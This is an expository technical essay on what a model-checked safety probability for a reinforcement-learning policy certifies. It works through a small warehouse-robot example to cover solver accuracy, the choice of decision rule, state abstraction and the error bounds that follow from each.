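# What a model-checked safety probability for a learned policy certifies

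## The number and the conditions attached to it

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, given a mathematical model of it. Its established uses include distributed protocols that make random choices, and machines with noisy sensors or parts that wear out. More recently, researchers have applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which today is usually a neural network. Nobody can tell from the network's weights how often it will cause an accident, but a model checker can compute a figure, often to several decimal places.

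The safety probability is a theorem about the model. Model-based verification is "only as good as the model of the system", according to *Quest for correctness*, a set of lecture slides from RWTH Aachen. So anyone who has to act on such a figure needs to know what went into it.

### A robot in a warehouse

Suppose a robot drives through a warehouse for 100 steps. At each step it is either clear of obstacles or close to one. From "clear" it stays clear with probability 0.99 and becomes close with probability 0.01. When it is close it can brake, which still ends in a collision with probability 0.01, or accelerate, which ends in one with probability 0.51. If there is no collision, the robot is clear again at the next step. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic small.)

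This description is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and each action available there, the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An engineer can write the MDP by hand or estimate it from data. Either way, it stands in for the real surroundings, and from here on it is called the "environment model".

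Many such models use the input language of PRISM, a widely used model checker. In it the whole warehouse takes a few lines:

```
mdp
module robot
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 clear, 1 close, 2 collision
  [drive]      s=0 -> 0.99:(s'=0) + 0.01:(s'=1);
  [brake]      s=1 -> 0.99:(s'=0) + 0.01:(s'=2);
  [accelerate] s=1 -> 0.49:(s'=0) + 0.51:(s'=2);
  [stop]       s=2 -> (s'=2);
endmodule
label "collision" = s=2;
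```

Each line in square brackets names an action, then the state in which it is available, then the possible next states with their probabilities.

The MDP leaves one thing open, namely what the robot does when it is close. The policy settles that. Here the trained network brakes with probability 0.98 and accelerates with probability 0.02, so the chance of a collision in a close step is

$$0.98 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.51 = 0.0098 + 0.0102 = 0.02.$$

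Slightly more than half of the risk comes from the 2% of choices in which the robot accelerates. Fixing the policy leaves only probabilistic transitions, which form the induced Markov chain. In this chain, the robot goes from clear to close with probability 0.01 and from close to collision with probability 0.02, and otherwise it is clear.

The last ingredient is the property, a precise statement of the event whose probability someone wants. Model checkers take properties in a formal notation, commonly probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. For the robot one might write

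`P<0.02 [ F<=100 "collision" ]`

and read it aloud as "the probability that the robot collides within 100 steps is less than 0.02". `F` stands for "eventually" (or "future"), and `<=100` restricts it to the first 100 transitions. The answer is true or false. To get the number itself one writes `P=?` in place of `P<0.02`.

The same formula has a different meaning when the policy is not yet fixed. PRISM's *The P operator* explains that on an MDP with open choices, the bound must hold for all possible policies, and numerical queries return the minimum or maximum probability over them. For the robot, the maximum is 0.396, reached by a policy that accelerates whenever it is close. The formula above is therefore false for the MDP, although it is true for the induced chain. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) also reports different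 values with and without a policy. On a grid with two moving obstacles, the probability of a collision in fewer than 100 steps is 0.84 under a trained policy, compared with 1.0 for the grid without the policy.

### From a trained network to a Markov chain

Working out the induced chain by hand is easy with three states. For realistic models a tool has to do it. COOL-MC is an open-source program that connects trained networks with a model checker called Storm, and Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, describe how it builds the chain:

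1. The tool starts in the model's initial state and passes that state to the network as a list of numbers, such as a position and a fuel level.
2. The network returns an action. The tool looks the action up in the MDP and adds the states that can follow it, with their probabilities. It ignores the actions that the network did not choose.
3. The tool does the same for every state it has just added, until no new states turn up.
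4. Storm receives the finished chain and the property, and computes the probability.

If the network returns a distribution over actions, as the robot's does, Gross and Spieker keep every action with a probability above zero and weight its outcomes:

$$P(s, s') = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s, a, s').$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s,a,s')$ is the MDP's probability of then landing in $s'$. The 0.02 above is this sum with two terms. (The original COOL-MC took only the most probable action, and the next section shows how much that can matter.)

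The tool follows only the actions the policy chooses, so the chain it builds is often far smaller than the full MDP. In a taxi example from Gross and colleagues, the MDP had 8,576 states and the chain had 252. On a 10×10 grid with moving obstacles, the full MDP had about 119 million transitions and Storm ran out of memory, but the chain had 29 million and fit. The size of the network hardly matters, since the tool only queries it. But the method needs discrete states and actions, and a policy without memory.

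In the second step, if the network returns an action that is unavailable in the current state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, according to Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*. Storm therefore analyses the network together with this rule.

A policy can be called "verified" without any model of its environment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise methods from multi-step ones. A step-wise method analyzes only the network. It might prove that the network never selects "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead and sensor noise is within some limit. This result is useful and needs no assumptions about how the warehouse behaves, but it doesn't give a collision probability over 100 steps. A network can choose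 well in most states and still fail over a whole run. In one of Gross's experiments, a simulated taxi had to keep a fuel reserve whenever it carried a passenger. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met the requirement with probability 0.

### A hundred steps of arithmetic

Write $c_n$ for the probability that a robot that is now clear collides within the next $n$ steps, and $k_n$ for the same probability when it is now close. With no steps left both are zero. Otherwise

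$$c_n = 0.99\,c_{n-1} + 0.01\,k_{n-1}, \qquad k_n = 0.02 + 0.98\,c_{n-1}.$$

The left equation covers a clear robot, which either stays clear or becomes close, with $n-1$ steps to go in both cases. The right equation covers a close robot, which collides at once with probability 0.02 and otherwise becomes clear again.

One step gives $c_1 = 0$ and $k_1 = 0.02$, since a clear robot cannot collide in a single step. Two steps give $c_2 = 0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002$. Three steps give $c_3 = 0.99 \times 0.0002 + 0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.000398$, and four steps give $c_4 = 0.000596$. Each further step adds a little under 0.0002. Continuing the calculation in a spreadsheet with two columns and a hundred rows gives $c_{100} = 0.0194206$, which rounds to 0.0194.

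A rough calculation confirms the size of the collision probability. In 100 steps the robot moves from a close position about 0.98 times on average, and each such move has a 0.02 risk of collision, which gives 0.0196. The correct value is slightly lower because a run ends at its first collision. Storm does essentially the same calculation, with one equation per state.

### What "0.0194" abbreviates

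Written out in full, the result is a conditional sentence. If

1. the calculation is accurate,
2. the policy on the deployed robot is the policy that the checker analysed,
3. the model's states keep every distinction that matters to the outcome,
4. the transition probabilities are right,
5. nothing that can really happen is missing from the model,
6. the robot starts where the model starts and drives for the number of steps in the property, and
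7. the property captures the harm that people care about,

then the probability of that harm is 0.0194.

Model checking proves the sentence as a whole, but it does not establish items 2 to 7. The second condition fails if an engineer retrains the network and keeps the old figure. The third is in doubt if "close" covers both a hand's breadth and two metres and the danger differs between them. The fourth depends on where the 0.01 and the 0.51 came from. The fifth fails if the robot is standing across an aisle with a flat battery, because none of the model's three states covers that situation.

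When a condition fails, the theorem is still true but no longer applies. The real probability may then be higher than 0.0194, or lower, since a cautious modeller can easily overstate a risk. Even a small failure can cause a large error. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses a children's board game as its example. With fair dice, the best possible chance of winning is 0.63. When the probability of each face can vary by 1/36 around 1/6, the best chance of winning lies anywhere between 0.43 and 0.80, and this variation in the dice matters far more than the player's strategy.

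Verification researchers know that the guarantee is conditional, and some say so. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) states that the guarantee holds "under the given model". *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) describes formal assurance as "conditioned on the system model being aligned with reality" and formally compares the model with the actual environment. The two share states and actions, but each has its own transition probabilities and distribution over starting states. The comparison can therefore expose a wrong probability or a robot that starts in the wrong places, but it cannot represent the flat battery. The list above goes beyond the single condition that the model match reality because its conditions can fail separately, and different evidence bears on each.

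### Start, horizon and harm

The last two conditions concern the question that someone put to the model checker, so a reader can often check them without knowing anything about warehouses or networks. Pranger and colleagues define the model-checked probability as a function of two things, the state in which a run starts and the number of steps it may take. For the robot the function looks like this:

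| Steps | Starting clear | Starting close |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| 10 | 0.0018 | 0.0216 |
| 100 | 0.0194 | 0.0388 |
| 1,000 | 0.1795 | 0.1958 |
| no limit | 1 | 1 |

All ten values are correct for the same robot in the same model. If its charging dock stands next to a wall, so that every trip begins close to an obstacle, the figure for 100 steps doubles. Reports seldom show this effect. The checker usually computes a value for every state, but by default it prints only the initial state's value, according to PRISM's *Syntax And Semantics*. If the modeller declares several initial states, PRISM returns a range instead, here 0.0194 to 0.0388.

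The horizon matters even more. If a step lasts one second, 100 steps take less than two minutes, while an eight-hour shift takes 28,800 steps, and the probability of a collision during the shift is 0.997. With no time limit a collision is certain, because the robot keeps getting close to things and each occasion carries the same 2% risk. Readers can therefore assess the claim "the collision probability is 0.0194" only if it includes the conditions "within 100 steps, starting clear".

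A horizon can be a number of completed tasks instead of a number of steps. Gross tested six small networks that each steered a simulated taxi through two passenger jobs, and all six completed both jobs with probability 1. He then checked the same networks, unchanged, on three jobs. Four again reached probability 1, but the other two completed the third job with probability 0. Their faults lay in states after the second job, which the two-job property did not cover, so the first result gave no sign of them.

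The probability also depends on the event chosen. In the warehouse, "collides within 100 steps" has probability 0.0194, while "comes close to an obstacle within 100 steps" has probability 0.634. If only collisions under acceleration do real damage, the relevant figure is 0.0099. Each could reasonably be called a safety probability. The probabilities can differ even more, as they did for Gross's taxis. He checked the same six networks against the fuel-reserve rule, which requires the taxi to finish both jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel. Four networks satisfied the rule with probability 1. The other two satisfied it with probability 0, although they finished both jobs with probability 1.

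### In what sense the number is exact

Papers in this field often call their results exact. Gross and colleagues use the term "exact model checking", and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) contrasts "exact probabilities" with statistical estimates. The word describes only the first condition on the list. It means that the checker worked through the whole chain and did not rely on a sample of runs.

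Even for the chain, the number depends on the solver's precision. Storm's default is $10^{-6}$, which the user can loosen. When Volk and colleagues set it to 0.1, the board game's 0.6314 came out as 0.5815. At ordinary settings the numerical error is tiny, and it's fair to treat 0.0194206 as correct to the last digit for the chain being checked. Changing the 0.01 in the model's first transition to 0.011 gives 0.0213, which is equally correct for the changed chain.

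The usual alternative is to sample. A simulator plays the chain forward many times with random numbers and counts the collisions. Ten thousand runs of the robot would give about 194 of them, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.0167 to 0.0221. PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking* gives a formula for the number of runs that guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$:

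$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

An error of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence requires about 1.84 million sampled runs. Fixing the fourth decimal place, with $\varepsilon = 0.00005$, requires about 738 million. Model checking reaches that precision with a hundred rows of a spreadsheet, which is its main advantage when the chain fits into memory.

A confidence interval from sampling is no more realistic than the exact figure of 0.0194, because it accounts only for random error in the simulation. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) defines such an interval as one that contains the unknown true value with a stated confidence, where the true value is what an exact calculation on the same model would give. Every simulated run draws each next state from the same transition probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Sampling replaces the first condition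 with a confidence level and leaves the other six unchanged.

Simulation can also violate the second condition with little notice. If someone runs PRISM's simulator on the MDP instead of the induced chain, it displays a warning and settles each open choice uniformly at random. The simulated robot then brakes only half the time when it is close, and the estimate comes out near 0.226. Ten thousand drives of the actual robot would be a different kind of evidence, because each next state would come from the real warehouse rather than the model.

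## Check the calculation and the policy that was analysed

An accurate calculation is the easiest condition to meet for the robot's 0.0194. The property covers only 100 steps, so the checker needs only 100 rounds of arithmetic. Many published properties have no step limit and concern whether the system ever reaches a bad state, so the checker needs a rule for when to stop calculating. For years, the usual rule could stop the calculation far from the true value.

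### When to stop

Suppose the robot can now finish its shift. At each step when it is clear, it parks for good with probability 0.0001, so it stays clear with probability 0.9899. From a clear position, it becomes close and then collides with probability 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, and it parks with probability 0.0001. Otherwise it ends up clear again and the same odds apply. The probability that it collides before it parks is therefore 0.0002 / (0.0002 + 0.0001), which is exactly 2/3.

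Most model checkers compute such a number by value iteration. The program gives the collision state the value 1 and every other state 0. In each round, it replaces each state's value with the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. If the model still has open choices, it takes the highest or lowest average over the actions. After $n$ rounds, each value is the probability of a collision within $n$ steps, so this is the same calculation as for $c_n$ and $k_n$. The values rise towards the true answer but typically never reach it. The program usually stops when no value has changed by more than some tolerance, often $10^{-6}$, in the last round.

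For the parking robot, this rule stops the program after about 17,800 rounds, at 0.6633, while the values are still slowly rising. That result is 0.0034 too low, an error more than 3,000 times the tolerance. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) point out in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that the tolerance in general has no formal relation to the final error. Values that start at 0 and rise are always too low, so a collision probability computed this way makes the policy look safer than it is.

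Much larger errors are possible. *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, by Baier, Klein and colleagues, tested a 41-state model in which the correct probability is 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.1943, and another checker, MRMC, returned 0. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) used a different small model in which the correct value is 0.75. PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248 at a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. Tightening the tolerance to $10^{-8}$ gave 0.7497, which is closer but still has no guarantee of accuracy.

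These are small examples that show the fault clearly. Hartmanns and Kaminski say that value iteration converges fast enough on most case studies, although the problem has also appeared in standard benchmarks. I expect it mainly where a system can run for a long time before anything decisive happens, as is often the case in models of rare accidents.

### Closing in from both sides

Haddad and Monmege, in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, dealt with the stopping problem by running two calculations side by side, one rising from 0 and the other falling from 1. The true value always lies between them, so the program can stop once the gap is less than twice the tolerance and report the midpoint. After 17,800 rounds the parking robot's two values are 0.6633 and 0.6683, so the third decimal is still uncertain. Guaranteeing an error of at most $10^{-6}$ takes about 44,000 rounds.

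The program must first find the states from which a collision is impossible and set them to 0. Otherwise a state like "parked", which the robot never leaves, would start at 1 in the upper calculation and stay at 1. The program can find these states by looking only at which transitions exist. If the model has open choices, it may also have to merge groups of states in which a policy could stay indefinitely.

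Sound value iteration, Quatmann and Katoen's method, gets more out of each round. It splits the runs into those that are decided within $k$ steps and those that are still going. Write $r_k$ for the probability of a collision within $k$ steps and $u_k$ for the probability that the robot has neither collided nor parked by then. The true probability $p$ satisfies

$$r_k + u_k\,\ell_k \;\le\; p \;\le\; r_k + u_k\,h_k.$$

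For each undecided state, the program takes the runs that start there and are decided within $k$ steps, and computes the share that end in a collision. The lowest share is $\ell_k$ and the highest is $h_k$. For the parking robot after 17,800 rounds, $r_k$ is 0.6633 and $u_k$ is 0.0050, and the shares are 0.6667 from clear and 0.6734 from close. These values already place the answer between 0.66666 and 0.66671. In its authors' tests on a large set of benchmarks, the method gave an average speed-up of about 20% over interval iteration.

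Switching to an entirely different algorithm does not automatically help. *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, March 2026) compares value iteration with two alternatives. Policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy, can go wrong if the evaluation is only approximate. Linear programming turns the model into an optimisation problem, and the paper presents a family of small models on which every floating-point solver tested gave wrong results.

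### Rounding, exact fractions and proofs

Rounding can still make guaranteed bounds wrong. Computers usually store a probability to about 16 significant digits in binary, and even the robot's 0.01 has no exact binary form. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Hartmanns, 2021) uses a small test chain whose true probability is $\tfrac12 + 10^{-18}$, so the property "at most ½" is false. PRISM in its default setting reported that it was true, and so did Storm, even with the option that requests a sound algorithm. Both gave the right answer when set to calculate with exact fractions.

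An error of $10^{-18}$ in a collision probability is harmless, but here it reversed a yes/no verdict. A reader who is told only "property satisfied" also needs the probability to see how close it was to the threshold. Exact fractions remove the rounding error, but they make the calculation slow and work only for relatively small models. Hartmanns instead keeps ordinary arithmetic and always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up.

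Programming mistakes remain possible, and some have occurred even in the improved methods. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration had a subtle omission, which affected one of 78 benchmark models. They also found that one tool's interval iteration for expected rewards never finishes on some inputs. Their own version of interval iteration has a computer-checked proof that covers the mathematics, the low-level code and its rounding. It runs inside the model checker mcsta at a speed comparable to that of unverified tools.

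A certificate takes a different approach: it lets someone check the answer without trusting the program that produced it. To certify an upper bound, the solver supplies one number per state. If a further round of value iteration would not raise any of these numbers, then each of them is at least as large as the true probability. For the parking robot, take 0.67 for clear and 0.6766 for close. One more round gives

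$$0.9899 \times 0.67 + 0.01 \times 0.6766 = 0.669999, \qquad 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.67 = 0.6766.$$

Neither number has gone up, so the collision probability from clear is at most 0.67. This bound holds regardless of how the two numbers were found. A lower bound also needs evidence that the robot can reach the collision state.

In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) added such certificates to Storm and wrote a formally verified program to check them. They certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances. Producing the certificate typically took up to four times as long as an ordinary run, and usually timed out for models with more than $10^7$ states.

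The certificate covers the MDP that Storm solved, but not the software that built the MDP from a PRISM file, which Chatterjee and colleagues state is unverified. For a learned policy, there is also the tool that assembles the chain from the network's outputs. A certificate can therefore be perfect but apply to the wrong chain. In practice, this seems to me a more likely source of error than the solver, since good solvers are now available to anyone who selects them.

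### The rule that turns scores into actions

A trained network is not yet a policy. It typically outputs a score $z_a$ for each action, and something else has to turn the scores into a choice. One common rule converts them to probabilities with the softmax function,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a/T}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/T}},$$

and draws an action at random. The temperature $T$ is a setting outside the network. At $T=1$ the warehouse robot brakes with probability 0.98 when it is close and accelerates with probability 0.02. Another common rule, called greedy, always takes the action with the highest score. With the same weights and the original warehouse model (no parking), the choice of rule gives these results:

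| Rule when the robot is close | Chance of accelerating | Collision within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0.0098 |
| Sampled, temperature 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.0100 |
| Sampled, temperature 1 | 0.02 | 0.0194 |
| Greedy, but 5% of actions uniformly random | 0.025 | 0.0218 |
| Sampled, temperature 2 | 0.125 | 0.0687 |
| Worst case over all actions with positive probability | 1 | 0.396 |

The greedy figure, 0.0098, is right for a robot that always brakes. If the deployed robot draws its actions at random, the right figure is 0.0194, about twice as high. The row with 5% random actions gives the risk if someone leaves exploration switched on. Many training methods make the system try random actions to discover new behaviour, and engineers are supposed to turn this off after training.

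The worst case instead measures how bad things could get if an adversary chose among the actions the policy allows. That bound holds even if the robot's random number generator fails. But softmax gives every action a probability above zero, so the policy allows every available action. An untrained softmax network would also get 0.396, because the figure depends on the warehouse and not on how well the robot has learned to drive.

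The greedy policy can be less safe than the sampled one. If the network gave accelerating a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.02, the greedy robot would accelerate every time and collide with probability 0.396. The sampled robot would still brake nearly half the time and collide with probability 0.23.

Gross and Spieker compared the two rules on trained networks. In Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road, both rules gave a 0.7 probability of getting across. On the grid with moving obstacles, both gave a 0.84 probability of collision. In Crazy Climber, where a player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, the collision probability was 0.0 in the greedy analysis and 1.0 for the sampled policy. The Crazy Climber property has no step limit, which probably explains the extreme gap. Without a limit, even the warehouse robot is certain to collide.

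The greedy analysis is popular partly because it is fast. It took 1.5 seconds on the obstacle grid, compared with 1,325 seconds for the sampled policy. Sampling also removes much of the advantage of building only the states the policy can reach. In all four of Gross and Spieker's tests, the sampled policy's chain had the same number of states as the full model.

### Ranges for the policy's probabilities

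When a state includes a continuous value, such as an exact distance in metres, the checker treats a group of states as one, but the network's action probabilities vary within the group. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) compute a lower and an upper limit for each action's probability across the group. The result is an interval MDP, a model with ranges in place of exact probabilities. If the robot's chance of accelerating ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 depending on its exact distance, its collision probability would lie between 0.0146 and 0.0337.

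Bacci and Parker report only an upper bound, which holds for every starting state in a chosen region. The method covers randomness in the policy's choices, but not noise in what the system perceives, random responses from the environment (such as slips on a slippery floor), or anything the system cannot observe. Bacci and Parker say that some of these could be added, but even a low published bound does not account for them.

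The horizons are short, from 6 to 20 steps, because longer ones exceeded a three-hour limit. In a cruise-control task with a 7-step horizon, the upper bound on the probability of hitting the car in front ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on how the authors grouped the states and how much precision they requested. All of these bounds can be valid at once, so a bound of 0.62 does not mean that the policy is dangerous. The 0.031 bound is the most informative because it is the lowest.

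### Same weights, different behaviour

Many real policies have memory, which the chain-building method does not handle as it stands. A network may store information about past inputs, or its input may include the last four camera frames so that it can estimate speed. The policy's action then depends on more than the current state, so one entry per state cannot describe the policy.

Suppose a robot counts its close encounters and accelerates on every fiftieth one. On average it accelerates 2% of the time, like the sampled robot. If the count starts at zero, the robot will almost certainly not reach its fiftieth encounter within 100 steps, so its collision probability is 0.0098. If the count starts at 49, the probability is about 0.32. Including the robot's memory in the state, here the count, fixes this but multiplies the number of states. With four stacked frames, even a three-state model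 could need up to 81 combinations.

The deployed hardware can also change the policy. Suppose braking scores 2.0001 and accelerating scores 2.0000, so the greedy robot brakes. To save memory, an engineer then converts the network to 16-bit numbers, which in the usual half-precision format are about 0.002 apart in this range. Both scores become 2, and the robot's action depends on how its software breaks ties. If the software chooses to accelerate, the collision probability rises from 0.0098 to 0.396. A sampled robot would behave almost as before, since its two probabilities were already almost equal. Differences in preprocessing can have similar effects, for instance if the checker gave the network the distance in metres and the robot's software gives it in centimetres.

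A retrained network needs a new analysis, even if it earns more reward. If a system keeps learning while it operates, the safety probability applies only to the frozen version that was analysed.

### Language models as policies

A language model can also be the policy. A tool describes each state in a prompt, reads an action from the reply and builds the chain as before. The policy under analysis includes the prompt template, the decoding settings, and the code that interprets replies and handles those with no valid action. If the deployed model receives the whole conversation so far, its actions can depend on earlier states, so a check that used a fresh prompt for each state analysed a different policy.

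The tool also has to account for replies that vary. Suppose a language model steers the warehouse robot and, when close, answers "brake" 98 times out of 100. A tool that queries the model once per state and records the answer as a fixed rule will usually report 0.0098, and two times in a hundred it will report 0.396. It will never report 0.0194, the correct figure for the model's actual behaviour. To calculate that figure, the tool needs the probabilities of the possible replies, or enough repeated queries to estimate them. If it uses estimates, the result has a sampling error.

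Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, may not remove all the variation. When a computer adds numbers, their order can slightly change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. A server that handles many requests together may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. This usually makes no difference, but if two continuations are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

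### What to ask for

The report should include a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short code that in practice changes if even one bit of the file does. Comparing it with the hash of the file on the robot shows whether both are the same network. The hash does not cover the decision rule, so the report should also state whether actions are chosen greedily or sampled, the temperature, any exploration, and what happens when the network picks an unavailable action. It should describe the inputs, any memory and the number format. For a language model, it should also include the prompt template and the code that parses the replies.

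A reader needs to know the solver's name, version, method and tolerance, and whether the tolerance limits the error in the answer or only the change in the last iteration. If the property has no step limit and the report gives only "value iteration, $10^{-6}$", the reader has reason to ask for a second run with a sound method or exact fractions.

When the chain is small enough, an engineer can also test the policy directly by feeding every state in the chain to the deployed software and comparing its action probabilities with the ones the checker used. The taxi chain from COOL-MC had 252 states, and there is little excuse for skipping this test on a system of that size.

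## Check what the states leave out by being coarse

The warehouse model sorts every situation short of a collision into "clear" or "close". A real robot's speed, heading and distance to the nearest shelf can each take any value in some range. A model checker needs a finite list of states, so someone has to replace the continuous system with a coarser one, which is called abstraction. How they do this determines whether the model meets the third condition, that its states keep every distinction that matters to the outcome.

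### From continuous values to a list of states

The usual way to model positions and speeds is to cut the range of each variable into intervals. With 50 intervals for distance and 50 for speed, the model has 2,500 cells, and each cell becomes one state. *FAUST²* (Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate, 2014) describes a program that picks one representative point in each cell, computes the probability of moving from that point into every other cell, and uses the result for the whole cell.

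A grid works badly for data with dozens of measurements per record, because almost all the cells would be empty. Researchers who model hospital patients, for example, often use a clustering algorithm to group similar records and treat each cluster as a state. They get the transition probabilities by counting how often patients move from one cluster to another.

The model also has to divide time into discrete steps. Suppose it records the robot's position once a second, and the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second. The robot can be in front of a post 40 centimetres thick at one step and behind it at the next. If the model counts a collision only when a recorded position lies inside the post, it misses about 73% of collisions with the post.

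### One state, many risks

Suppose "close" covers distances from 0.1 to 2 metres, and the chance of a collision in a close step falls steadily with the distance $d$ in metres, as $0.041 - 0.02d$. The chance is then 0.039 at 0.1 metres, 0.02 in the middle and 0.001 at 2 metres. The finite model can use only one value for the whole cell, and Soudjani and colleagues' procedure allows any point in the cell to supply it. The probability of a collision within 100 steps is 0.0194 with the middle point, 0.0375 with the nearest and 0.0010 with the farthest.

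The midpoint gives the right answer if, regardless of what happened earlier, the robot's close encounters are spread evenly over the range. If three quarters of them fall in the nearer half, the average risk rises to about 0.025 and the 100-step figure to 0.0240.

A modeller can avoid choosing a point by estimating the average risk from logged drives, but the logs contain the mix of distances that one particular policy produced. If the retrained robot cuts corners more tightly, the average risk in "close" goes up even though the warehouse is the same, so the old MDP is wrong for the new policy. This is easy to overlook because an MDP is supposed to describe the surroundings independently of the policy that acts in them.

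### When the past matters

Even a correct average can give a wrong result. Suppose the warehouse has a narrow aisle, where every close encounter happens at 0.1 metres, and a wide one, where every encounter happens at two metres. Each morning a coin toss decides where the robot works that day. At the first encounter the chance of a collision is 0.02, exactly as in the model. The results nevertheless drift apart:

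| Steps | Model with "clear" and "close" | Two aisles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0194 | 0.0193 |
| 1,000 | 0.180 | 0.165 |
| 28,800 (an eight-hour shift) | 0.997 | 0.624 |

A robot that has had fifty encounters without a collision is probably in the wide aisle, so its chance of a collision at the next encounter is about 0.006. The model still uses 0.02 because neither of its states records the aisle. The coarse process is no longer Markov, because what happens next depends on the past as well as on the current state.

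Here the model overstates the risk, but it can also understate it. If every encounter knocks the robot slightly off course, so that it passes nearer to the shelves afterwards, the risk grows during the day, and an average taken from the first hour is too low.

Grouping states is harmless exactly when all the detailed states in a group have the same total probability of moving into each other group. This property is called strong lumpability. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) restates Kemeny and Snell's theorem that the grouped process is Markov for every starting distribution if and only if this property holds.

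The textbook example, which also appears in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016), is the weather in the Land of Oz. Rainy and snowy days are each followed by a nice day with probability 1/4, so merging rain and snow into "bad weather" passes the test. Merging rain with nice weather fails it, because snow follows a rainy day with probability 1/4 and a nice day with probability 1/2.

Most groupings fail this test, so the lumped process is "not usually" Markov, according to *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007). The group "close" fails because the chance of collision within it ranges from 0.001 to 0.039. A result can still be correct when the test fails. If the robot's distance is drawn afresh at each encounter, the coarse process is still Markov and 0.0194 is correct, but the modeller has to defend that assumption.

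### How many cells an error bound demands

For gridded systems, a standard formula limits the damage. Abate, Katoen and co-authors published it in 2010, and Soudjani and colleagues built it into their program. If $p$ is the continuous model's probability and $\hat p$ is the finite model's, then

$$|p - \hat p| \;\le\; N\,h\,\delta\,V.$$

$N$ is the number of steps in the property. $\delta$ is the diameter of the largest cell, meaning the greatest distance between two points in it. $V$ is the volume of the safe set, which for a single variable is a length. $h$ is a Lipschitz constant for the transition density $t(s' \mid s)$, which describes how likely the system is to land near $s'$ when it starts from $s$. Moving the starting point by some distance changes the density by at most $h$ times that distance.

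Two points in the same cell are at most $\delta$ apart, so their densities differ by at most $h\delta$ at any landing point. Integrating this difference over the safe set gives an error of at most $h\delta V$ for one step. Over $N$ steps the errors add up to at most $Nh\delta V$, which is the formula.

To see what this costs, take a single variable, scaled so that the safe set runs from 0 to 1. Let the next value be normally distributed around the current one, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The steepest slope of that bell curve is 24.2, which is $h$. For 100 steps and an error of at most 0.01,

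$$100 \times 24.2 \times \delta \times 1 \le 0.01,$$

so $\delta$ can be at most 0.0000041, and the grid needs about 242,000 cells. A computer can handle that.

Four such variables, say two positions and two speeds, each with independent noise, have a steeper joint density, with $h$ about 1,536. A cubic cell with side $w$ also has diameter $2w$. The same error therefore requires about 31 million intervals per variable, or $9 \times 10^{29}$ cells.

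The true error is usually far smaller than the formula's bound, because the formula applies the steepest slope everywhere. For this bell curve, a direct calculation of how far the distribution shifts gives a per-step error of about $4\delta$ instead of $24\delta$. One variable then needs only 40,000 cells, but four variables still need about $4 \times 10^{19}$. Soudjani and colleagues also offer adaptive grids, which start coarse and split only the cells where the local error is high. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (2015) derives a separate error term for each dimension, so that a program can process the dimensions in parallel.

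Shorter time steps make the grid problem worse. Halving the step doubles $N$. If the noise builds up like a random walk, halving the step also halves the variance per step, which doubles $h$ for a single variable. The grid then needs four times as many cells.

A finite grid also leaves out part of an unbounded state space. In a one-variable example from *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015), the error in the process's density is at most $86.8\delta$ plus a term for the part of the line outside the grid. A wider grid shrinks the second term but needs more cells.

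The formula also requires the density to change smoothly with the starting point, which a learned policy can violate. A greedy network switches abruptly from one action to another, say from braking to accelerating at 1.37 metres, and the density jumps there. No finite $h$ then exists, so the formula can't be applied until the modeller treats those boundaries separately. A sampled policy avoids the jump because its probabilities change continuously, although they may still change very steeply.

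*Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) surveys the alternatives that need no grid. One is a barrier certificate, a function on the continuous states that satisfies certain inequalities at every step. Finding one proves an upper limit on the probability of reaching the unsafe region.

### Guaranteed intervals and plain approximations

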